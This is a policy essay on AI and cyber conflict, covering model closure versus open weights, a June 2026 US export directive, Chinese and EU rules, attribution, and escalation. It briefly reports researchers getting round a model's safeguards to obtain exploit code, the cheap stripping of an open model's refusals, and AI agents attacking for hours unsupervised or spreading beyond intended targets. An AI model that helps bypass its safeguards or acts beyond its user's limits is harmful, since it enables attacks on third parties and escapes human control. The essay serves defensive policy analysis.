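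Publishing a security fix can help attackers if users have not yet received it. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore also need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

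Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a flood of serious vulnerability disclosures that October. He saw the pressure this put on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were now repairing flaws. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had argued in June that it was too late to reserve powerful hacking abilities for well-meaning users. Even if Uren is right, organisations can still use whatever delay remains, and Uren agreed with the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that they needed to prepare.

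### How much harm closure would prevent

A calculation with invented numbers can show how these findings fit together. Let 100 be the harm attackers would do with a powerful model that anyone could download. Suppose the developer keeps the model closed, and 80 percent of attackers switch to a substitute that is 90 percent as useful. The other 20 percent find nothing comparable and become half as harmful as before. If all attackers start out equally harmful and harm rises in proportion to usefulness, the remaining harm is

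0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82

Closure has cut harm by 18 percent. More generally, if s is the share of attackers who can switch, u is the usefulness of their substitute, and v is the share of their former harm that the others can still do, the fall is

F = s(1 − u) + (1 − s)(1 − v)

| Case | s | u | v | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 90% | 50% | 18% |
| Fewer attackers can switch | 70% | 90% | 50% | 22% |
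| Those who cannot switch do less harm | 80% | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| The substitute is slightly worse | 80% | 80% | 50% | 26% |
| The substitute is much worse | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The substitute catches up | 80% | 100% | 50% | 10% |

In the starting case, where 80 percent of attackers switch to a substitute, the result depends most on the substitute's quality. Changing that quality by ten percentage points changes the result by 8 points. An equal change in the share of attackers who can switch changes it by 4 points, and one in what the others can still do changes it by 2. If only 30 percent could switch, what the others can still do would matter most.

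Nobody has measured u for real attackers, but it could be well below 90 percent for difficult operations. When British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on a 32-step simulated attack in July 2026, it completed 17 steps on average, about 60 percent of the 28.5 that the most capable American models completed. If u were 60 percent, closure would cut harm by 42 percent. Steps are only a rough measure of usefulness, since an attack that stalls halfway may gain nothing or may already have reached the data the attacker wanted.

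Stolen access reduces the benefit of closure. Suppose half of those who switch keep using the closed model through stolen keys, with no loss of capability, while the other half use the 90 percent substitute. Closure then reduces harm by 14 percent instead of 18. The benefit is also smaller if the people who cannot switch were never very dangerous. If they account for only 5 percent of the original harm instead of 20, and no keys are stolen, closure prevents 12 percent of the harm instead of 18, however many of them there are.

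### Which attackers closure would hinder

Closing models should most hinder lone criminals who cannot steal a key or set up another model. Refusals and bans can stop them, and they have no colleagues to help them get around these barriers. If only half of lone criminals could switch to a substitute 80 percent as useful, and the rest could do only 30 percent of their former harm, the total harm they do would fall by 45 percent. But some people who work alone are skilled, as the French-speaking activist and the Zhuhai hacker showed.

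A tolerated gang has more ways to get around a ban. It can rent hardware or buy stolen keys, and its members can keep opening accounts because the police at home leave them alone. Much of its work may not need the best model. For example, a current open-weight model can easily write formal letters in English like Black Basta's. Closure would hinder such a gang mainly when it wanted something that only the newest closed models could do, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected software. Even then, it would hinder the gang only until a comparable open-weight model came out.

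State-backed contractors are the hardest to keep out, since their sponsor can pay for access, computing power or a specially adapted model. Chinese contractors can also use capable models made in China. Yet the Chinese seller of hacking tools, and perhaps GTG-1002, chose American closed models, which suggests that these had some advantage, even if only convenience. Limiting the most capable models to vetted users could deny contractors that advantage for several months, but a targeted ministry would be safer afterwards only if it repaired its systems in that time.

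## Whether one country's restrictions work when others release openly

When a government makes its developers keep a model closed, its companies immediately lose users, and its researchers and small firms lose a tool. The restriction hinders attackers only until a developer in another country publishes a model that does the same job. The open models available to a gang in Moscow therefore depend on the policy of the most permissive country whose developers can build a capable model.

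Preventing the open release of a capable AI model gets harder as more countries become able to build one. If five countries could, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping its developers from publishing, the chance that all five would succeed would be only about 59 percent.

### When two rivals would both restrict

This is a collective-action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself can leave everyone worse off. Suppose that only the United States and China can build a model useful to attackers. Using invented numbers, a country that publishes such a model gains 5 in trade and influence if it alone publishes, and 3 if both do. If either publishes, attackers harm both countries equally. The table gives the outcome for the United States first and China second.

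| United States | China | Outcome if harm is 4 | Outcome if harm is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts | Restricts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Restricts | Publishes | −4, 1 | −8, −3 |
| Publishes | Restricts | 1, −4 | −3, −8 |
| Publishes | Publishes | −1, −1 | −5, −5 |

When harm is 4, each country does better by publishing, regardless of what the other does, so both publish and end up at −1, even though both would get 0 if they both restricted. When harm is 8, a country that expects its rival to restrict will restrict too, because publishing alone would leave it at −3. Mutual restriction can then last, but only while each trusts the other. If harm is below 3, both countries prefer that both publish.

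In every version, a country whose rival publishes does better by publishing too, because it suffers the harm either way. This assumes the rival's model is just as useful to attackers. In the starting case of the earlier calculation, keeping models closed still cut harm by 18 percent because some attackers had no good substitute. A reduction of that size would justify restricting unilaterally only if harm exceeded about 17.

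The two countries may also suffer unequally. If the harm is 8 for the United States but only 2 for China, China publishes regardless of what the United States does. American restraint cannot change that, but attacks on Chinese companies might.

### The June 2026 directive

The United States has not stopped its developers from publishing model weights, but for 18 days in June 2026 it restricted foreigners' access to a closed model. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. They share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards.

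On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

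The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the order denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The tests reveal little about what Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, could have done for them.

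Some American organisations regained access to Mythos on 26 June. Four days later Commerce lifted the controls, and on 1 July Fable returned worldwide. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls.

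Washington could do all this only because the models were closed. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which British government testers found comparable to Mythos 5 on simulated attacks. A similar letter to Moonshot could not have retrieved the copies people had already downloaded.

### What export law can reach

American export law also covers giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which it calls a "deemed export". The order applied to Anthropic's foreign staff through this rule. The letter that ended the controls also dropped the licence requirement for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), which quotes it. It is less clear whether letting a foreigner query a model on an American server counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights.

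The same regulations largely exempt technology that its owner has published. The Biden administration's January 2025 controls on model weights covered some closed models and excluded published ones. The Trump administration abandoned that rule within months.

Congress or the Commerce Department could try to require a licence before an open model is published. But according to an article in Just Security, export controls on open models would do little about misuse at home and would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints".

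Hardware is the most plausible point of control when other countries release models openly. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A government can limit chip sales to a developer, or require companies that rent out computing power to know their customers. These measures would inconvenience a gang that needs the largest models, but not one whose work a small model can do.

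Another option is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not export to without a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025, and describes this as a way to block American access to their technology. But Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American goods and may deter customers, but it does not stop the company's models from circulating.

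### The House report on Chinese models

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The two Republican chairmen who wrote it had spent seven months asking why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool.

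Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports a House finding that the companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository. The best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. An Airbnb assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day runs on Alibaba's Qwen, on servers in the United States. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models and said that replacing one of them could take six months.

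Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because one team can download a file many times or never run it. But the committees also found that companies may not know which models they are using. Anysphere's customers did not learn that its flagship model was built on a Moonshot model until an outside developer worked it out.

The other findings concern distillation, Beijing's strategy and security. On security, the chairmen cite an estimate that removing most of the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model cost about $4,400. The model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

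The 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic testing of Chinese models. The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure. They also want threat information shared more widely. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, they asked President Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computing resources.

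Most of these measures would protect American customers from depending on China or from hidden flaws in a model. They would hardly affect a ransomware gang abroad, which is not subject to federal contracting rules. An American open-weight initiative might give the gang a better model unless developers test for dangerous abilities before they publish. Of these measures, sharing threat information and strengthening defences would help the gang's victims most.

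### American measures short of a ban

By mid-October 2026 the administration had added no further Chinese developers to the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Congress was considering narrower steps. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department, including on models derived from Chinese ones by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. That part will be hard to enforce if even a product's customers cannot tell which models it contains. Another bill, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

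The administration has also discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Officials hoped this would discourage use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

Diplomacy with China and industry opposition both constrain the US government. The House chairmen made their appeal hours after Trump returned from a friendly meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because demand for its chips rises when more people run their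 own models.

An article in Tech Policy Press agrees with the companies that bans are a bad idea but says developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. American law could impose that duty on Meta, but whether it applied to Moonshot or Z.ai would depend mostly on the Chinese government.

### Why Beijing allows open release

China's developers have commercial reasons to release their models openly. Webster notes that a successful open model attracts investors and engineers, and that people who build on Qwen may buy other services from Alibaba. American chip controls also make it hard for Chinese companies to serve many customers while training their next models, and open release lets customers run the models on their own hardware. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) describes a cycle in which wide use leads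 to improvements and then to wider use. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, cautions that it is uncertain whether these strategies will be profitable in the long run.

The government has political reasons too. Cheap Chinese models win goodwill abroad and undercut American companies. The House chairmen point out that China's State Council ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy wrote about combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which the chairmen read as a plan to make foreigners dependent.

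China's rules are stricter for services offered at home. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public must keep out banned content and use lawfully obtained training data. If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. But the measures exempt developers who do not serve the public in China. A company that lets foreigners download a model therefore has few duties under the measures to protect the people those foreigners might attack.

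In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them, while some observers concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk. Webster notes that Xi's next point was the need to "ensure security and controllability", and that Xi closed by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. The wording on openness also goes back to a 2017 plan, before today's language models existed.

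There are some signs that China is tightening access to its models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models, similar to those Washington had just lifted. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, although companies may want these agreements simply to earn money. Z.ai also limited GLM-5.3 to selected partners at first.

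Chinese companies' actions since then suggest the opposite. Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day early, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. It published the stronger K3.1 Pro in November. Webster argues that Beijing could have stopped such releases, so officials must have found the risk acceptable.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach many people online in China without being traced. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change their minds. In the table's terms, such attacks would increase the harm China suffers from publishing its own models. The hacker in Zhuhai has already tried using DeepSeek's model against Chinese systems. A serious attack on a Chinese bank or power company would probably do more than any American export rule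 to stop China from releasing its models openly.

### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of some open models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and explain the model to companies that build on it. Article 53 waives both duties for developers that publish the weights, the architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to European Commission guidelines from 2025, licences that require large customers to negotiate separate terms do not qualify, so some newer Chinese models may fall outside the exemption.

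The waiver does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Whether or not the weights are public, the developer of such a model must test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A common estimate of the number of calculations in training is 6 × P × T, where P is the number of parameters the model uses at a time and T is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, it trains on. Beam, an American open-weight model that Reflection AI released in October 2026, uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time. By this estimate, it would cross the threshold only after training on about 72 trillion tokens. An efficient model, or one distilled from a stronger model, could therefore be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a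 model, but only after noticing the danger.

The Act also covers foreign developers who put their models on the European market, which gives the EU some influence over Moonshot and Alibaba if they want European customers. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would not remove a copy held in Moscow.

### Whether restriction pushes allies towards Chinese models

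NTIA's report included the warning that countries unable to get open models from democracies may turn to China's. An article in Just Security adds that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model themselves.

The June directive gave allies a reason to look for alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to do this a "kill switch". The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for the most advanced models, so few other countries could build a replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend precautions including guaranteed access, shared regional computing and open-weight models as a hedge. They add that open-weight models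 are more capable in this role than people assume, but also more exposed politically.

Chinese open models are an imperfect hedge against losing access, because Beijing could close its next models and Washington could penalise companies that use Chinese ones. But nobody can switch off a copy that a ministry runs on its own computers, a protection Anthropic's customers did not have on 12 June.

There is much less evidence that restriction has made allies switch. In October 2026 the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, but the ranking does not show who switched or why. Qwen already had its 100,000 variants three months before the directive, and American companies, which Washington was not trying to cut off, adopted Chinese models because they were cheap. Price seems to explain most of the shift to Chinese models so far.

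The two kinds of restriction could also have different effects. Cutting foreigners off from a closed American model makes them look for one they can control, which might be a French or American open-weight model as easily as a Chinese one. Stopping American companies from publishing weights would remove the American alternatives. A government that did both would do the most to push its allies towards China. The claim is therefore plausible as a warning about combining the two restrictions, but nobody has measured the effect.

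### Whether open release amounts to supplying proxies

The opposite accusation is that a country whose developers publish powerful models is arming those who attack its rivals. The House chairmen nearly make this accusation when they write that Chinese developers are making "increasingly powerful cyber capabilities freely available". As an early warning, they cite public reports that someone used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model, to breach several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026.

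The breaches are evidence that attackers benefit from Chinese releases, but they are poor evidence that China supplied or sponsored the attackers, because anyone could have downloaded the same software.

The accusation that publishing a model amounts to supplying whoever misuses it is weak because it would also apply to the United States. CopyCop, the propaganda network that Russian military intelligence paid for, probably runs on an altered version of Meta's Llama 3. By that reasoning, the United States supplied a Russian intelligence operation, even though Meta offered the model to everyone and nobody has suggested that the US government meant it for Russian propagandists.

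A government that wanted to equip its proxies would also have little reason to publish a model. Publication gives the model to its rivals' defenders and hackers, and to criminals who may attack its own companies. Giving the proxies an adapted model privately would avoid this and leave less for outsiders to find.

The statements of intent that the chairmen quote are about customers, influence and dependence. Their report also has an annex on Z.ai and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, but working for the military does not show that a developer publishes its models to help criminals. Better evidence of intent to supply proxies would be an order to publish a model for their use, early access for hacking contractors, or state engineers removing a model's safeguards before giving proxies a copy. None of these has become public.

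Chinese officials now know more about the danger. American and British government testers have published what Chinese models can do in simulated attacks, and others have shown how cheaply users can remove the safeguards. Chinese officials who allow the next release without asking for tests can't claim they were unaware of the general risk, even if they know of no particular attack. Like some of the governments Byman described, they may be moving from neglect to toleration, but that falls short of arming a proxy. American officials who encourage open release without requiring tests are open to the same criticism.

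## Whether tolerated attacks can draw states into wider conflict

A conflict escalates when one side crosses a line that matters to the other, for example by answering a cyberattack with an airstrike, or a proxy's attack with an attack on its sponsor. A ransomware gang can't escalate a conflict between states alone, because some government has to decide that the gang's attack calls for action against another state.

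### Blaming the wrong state

A government that misidentifies its attacker may punish a country that did nothing. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how a crisis between the United States and China might escalate, lists mistaken blame for a third party's attack among the dangers that earlier writers identified. Tolerated attackers are easier to mistake for state hackers because the two may share a country, tools and sometimes clients.

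Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, describes why it is getting harder to tell groups apart by their malware and coding habits, which investigators used to rely on in part. A group that the security company Bitdefender calls SilkParasite, and links to China with medium confidence, spies on governments in Central Asia. It controls victims' computers with seven families of malware, written in several programming languages. Two of the families have the same overall design but different code. Bitdefender suspects that the group wrote one specification and had AI help turn it into a program twice, though it says the similarity is not conclusive. An investigator who saw only the code might have attributed the two programs to different groups.

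Skill has also become a weaker clue to who is behind an attack, since a lone activist with a good AI model can now do what once took a team. AI leaves traces, such as the unused test functions and placeholder encryption keys that Bitdefender found in SilkParasite's malware, but other groups that use AI may leave the same ones.

In a hypothetical case, investigators initially think it equally likely that state A or someone else carried out an attack, then find that the code matches A's style. If a match is eight times as likely when A is responsible, they should be 89 percent sure that A did it. If AI has made styles so easy to copy that a match is only twice as likely, they should be 67 percent sure. A separate clue from the attackers' servers, five times as likely if A is responsible, would raise their confidence from 67 to 91 percent.

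Doubt can also restrain governments. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,025 Americans judged possible responses to cyberattacks. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) gives an example in which intelligence agencies were 70 percent certain that China was responsible in one scenario and 40 percent certain that Britain was in the other. People supported retaliation less when the attribution was less certain, but the effect depended on which country was suspected. A mistaken attribution is therefore more dangerous when it is made confidently and blames a country the public already distrusts.

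### Clues that AI has changed less

Investigators still have other evidence, though each kind has its own weakness.

| Clue | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Servers, web domains and accounts that connect separate attacks | SilkParasite regularly changes its servers |
| Targets | Who would want the stolen data | A criminal may steal what a spy agency would also like to have |
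| Money | Who paid, as with the Russian officer's payments for CopyCop's websites | A gang that the state merely ignores may receive nothing from it |
| Human intelligence | What officials knew or ordered | Informants can lie, and governments rarely publish what they learn |
| The developer's logs | What the attackers asked a model to do, and sometimes where they work | The developer has none if the attackers run their own copy |

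To show that a government tolerated an attack, the victim needs evidence of what officials knew, such as informants' reports, intercepted messages or payment records. AI has done little to weaken these sources, but they can take months to produce anything, and an AI-assisted theft can be over in hours. In a crisis, leaders may have to respond before the best evidence arrives.

Logs may be out of reach as well. After the Taiwan intrusion, investigators did not know which developer to ask for them.

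### A proxy that exceeds its brief

A proxy can also provoke a rival in ways its sponsor did not want. In August 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on six hackers working for Iran's intelligence ministry, and said that some members of the group put their own profits ahead of the ministry's operations. Two of them had allegedly stolen data from an Iranian telecommunications company. Uren is wary of the claim, which appeared without corroboration midway through a long press release and may have been intended to divide the hackers from their employers. If it is true, hackers willing to steal from a company in their sponsor's country might also attack an American target that the ministry wanted left alone, and Washington would probably blame the ministry.

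AI gives a sponsor less time to step in. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude worked for up to four hours between human decisions. A contractor with several such agents could break into many organisations before an official saw a progress report. A sponsor could still step in if it ran the model itself, but a state that only tolerates a gang has no such control.

### An AI agent that spreads beyond its target

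Even obedient attackers may lose control of their software. In Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argue that state cyber operations have rarely caused serious escalation partly because people ran them and could pause, redirect or stop them. They worry about agents that could do the work of tens of experienced hackers over several months. Such an agent might spread into systems it was never meant to enter, or its victim might think it was targeting nuclear command systems. They consider this outcome unlikely but very serious.

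Cyberattacks spilled into other countries before hackers had AI agents. Hakmeh and colleagues recount that a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe hours before Russian tanks entered Ukraine in February 2022. European governments condemned Russia but did not respond with force.

An agent can choose its next target, which makes its spread harder to predict than that of ordinary malware, whose fixed instructions defenders can study. It may follow any connection it finds, for example from a software supplier to a power company or an army base. It may also do something its user did not intend, as happened on a small scale when the Zhuhai hacker's agent published its owner's files by mistake. A ransomware gang is less likely than an intelligence service to test its agents first or to have lawyers check the limits it sets for them.

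### A third party that provokes two rivals

An attacker may want two states to blame each other. Russian military hackers disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. Researchers soon found that the clues were false.

AI makes part of such a deception easier. A model can imitate another group's code and write messages in a language or dialect the attackers do not speak. An activist or a criminal gang could now attempt a forgery that once required specialists from an intelligence service.

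A convincing false trail is still hard to create, because forgers would need plausible servers and targets as well as code, and they could not control what the two governments' spies already knew about each other. A false trail might therefore be believed for days rather than months. That could be long enough to start a war if the two rivals were already close to fighting, so a direct line on which one government could ask the other about an attack would reduce the danger more than better code analysis would.

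### Retaliation against a state that only tolerated the attack

Even a state that correctly identifies its attackers may decide to punish the country hosting them. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan, whose Taliban government had sheltered al-Qaeda. No government has gone to war with a country for sheltering hackers. In 2015 an American drone strike killed an Islamic State hacker in Syria, and in 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said Hamas hackers were using, but neither strike risked war with a powerful host state the way bombing an office in Moscow would.

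Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, tested how far people hold sponsors responsible. They asked 735 US Army cadets at West Point how the United States should respond to an attack on its forces in Somalia that caused 12 casualties. Depending on the version, the attack was armed or digital, and the attackers were Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. When Iran's army was responsible, 27 percent wanted an armed strike on Iran. When Iran had sponsored insurgents, only 7 percent did, although most cadets in that group thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. When no sponsor was named, 72 percent preferred to retaliate against the insurgents and 8 percent against the state they suspected.

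A host state that gives attackers no help should be safer still, though the experiment did not include one. But the experiment also found that deniable attacks made some escalation more likely. Among cadets who read about a cyberattack, 40.7 percent chose to escalate, for example by answering with armed force or striking a proxy's sponsor, compared with 5 percent of those who read about an armed attack. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which does not count answering an armed attack with an armed attack as escalation. When Iranian-sponsored insurgents carried out the cyberattack, 54 percent of cadets escalated, compared with the 43 percent Sukin and Hedgecock would expect from random choice.

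AI could put more pressure on host states. If attackers run an open-weight model, which no developer can switch off, the victim has to rely on its own defences, persuade the host state to act, or attack the attackers' computers. The last option means operating inside another country's networks, which that country may treat as an attack even if it damages only criminals' machines.

### How rarely cyber incidents have escalated

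The record so far is reassuring. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, a Cato Institute paper, the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen (2019) examined 272 known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website. Of the other 35 responses, 25 were American counterattacks after repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. Retaliation was rarely more severe than the original operation. States also responded by other means, such as sanctions and criminal charges.

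*Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) extended the data to 2020 and counted 429 incidents. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, which announced the new version with a slightly different count, reports that 61 percent were espionage and fewer than 11 percent did serious damage. No incident scored above 6 on a severity scale that runs from 1 (probing a network) to 10 (mass death). The data record whether a third party started an operation on a state's behalf, but exclude criminal and other non-state incidents. They therefore describe how rival states treat each other's operations and leave out most attacks by gangs that a state merely tolerates.

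A survey experiment also found that Americans were less likely to support airstrikes in response to a cyberattack than to a conventional or nuclear attack that killed as many people. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider describe the experiment in Good Authority. Almost 1,100 people read about an attack on critical infrastructure, with the means of attack and the amount of damage varied. When the attack killed thousands of people, 62 percent supported airstrikes if it was nuclear and 55 percent if it was conventional, while 42 percent still did if it was a cyberattack.

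Jensen and Valeriano surveyed 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel for the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). Participants advised one of two invented countries, both nuclear-armed and in dispute over territory. Only some of the crises began with a cyber incident, and only half of the participants could choose cyber responses. Escalation was the least popular choice in all three countries, at 9.9 percent in the United States, 15.8 percent in Russia and 5.5 percent in Israel. Americans without cyber options more often chose a show of military force, which suggests that cyber responses can replace more dangerous ones. *How cyber operations can reduce escalation pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) used a wargame to study the same effect. None of these participants faced the consequences of their choices, and members of the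 public do not make such decisions, though leaders may worry about what the public will support.

The war in Ukraine provides evidence about how much damage cyberattacks do, but not about whether they lead to war, since Russia and Ukraine were already fighting. Hakmeh and colleagues conclude that Russian cyber operations have not had the strategic effect Moscow seems to have expected. Ukraine's government still works and its army can communicate, which they credit to better defences built since 2014, Western help, and institutions that adapted quickly. Some attacks did succeed, including one in 2023 that temporarily disabled Kyivstar, the country's largest telephone company. If even a large campaign by state hackers and proxies cannot disable a country, most tolerated gangs are unlikely to do enough damage to make war seem a reasonable response.

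### Colonial Pipeline, Costa Rica and Albania

Three attacks came closer than most to drawing governments into a confrontation. All of them happened before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

In May 2021 a criminal gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, drivers rushed to buy petrol, and many filling stations ran out. The gang said it had only wanted money. President Biden said that the United States did not believe the Russian government was involved but had strong reason to think the criminals lived in Russia. At a summit that June, he gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits to attack. The public evidence suggests that Russia at most tolerated the gang, but the attack still became an issue between the presidents of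 two nuclear-armed states.

The ransomware gang Conti began attacking Costa Rica in April 2022 and disrupted its tax and customs systems. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency in May and said the country was at war with Conti, which had called on Costa Ricans to overthrow their government. Conti had publicly sided with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, and some members passed information to Russian intelligence, but no public evidence shows that Moscow ordered this attack. Costa Rica showed restraint towards Russia, but it has no army, so its response is weak evidence of how a military power would behave.

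In July 2022 hackers calling themselves HomeLand Justice disrupted Albanian government services. Albania and the United States held the Iranian government directly responsible, which Iran denied. According to the Modern War Institute, Iran attacked because Albania had hosted a conference with the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Albania considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. It instead cut diplomatic relations with Iran and expelled its diplomats.

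| Case | State involvement | Strongest response towards the state |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline | Russia tolerated the gang at most | Presidential demands and warnings |
| Costa Rica | Russia tolerated Conti, with no known order to attack | None comparable; the emergency concerned the gang |
| Albania | Iran's own hackers, according to Albania and the United States | Break in diplomatic relations |

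The harshest response towards a state came where that state was most directly involved, even though the pipeline attack probably disrupted more people's lives. This matches what the cadets preferred. But three cases are too few to separate the effect of state involvement from differences in power. Albania had NATO's backing and little to lose from a break with Iran, while the United States had to consider how Russia would react.

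### Whether the past record still holds

Governments may continue to show restraint partly because they can get used to a large number of attacks. Lee heard Taiwan's daily count of intrusion attempts in almost every meeting on a visit in July 2026, and nobody mentioned it with alarm. More attacks of a familiar kind may lead to more defence spending and more arrests without a military response.

AI may also help defenders more than attackers. Maschmeyer (2026) argues in *Deception and Detection* that hacking depends on creative deception, which is difficult for AI models, while defence depends on recognising patterns, which they do well. However, GTG-20006 and SilkParasite both recently used AI for stealthy spying, which is some evidence against this argument.

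The opposing view is that past restraint came partly from a shortage of skilled people. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that this shortage was the main reason cyber operations did not have broad and lasting effects, and that AI agents will ease it. The war in Ukraine offers some support for this view. Just Security cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which found that Russian cyber operations became much cruder within weeks of the invasion as hackers used up the attacks they had prepared. Capable AI agents might have helped them sustain more sophisticated operations.

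Restraint may also have depended on relatively peaceful relations between states. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that cyber operations act as a pressure-release valve in periods of relative peace because they give leaders non-lethal options. When relations worsen, that effect can change quickly. A tolerated gang times its attacks for its own reasons, so it might shut down a port during a naval standoff.

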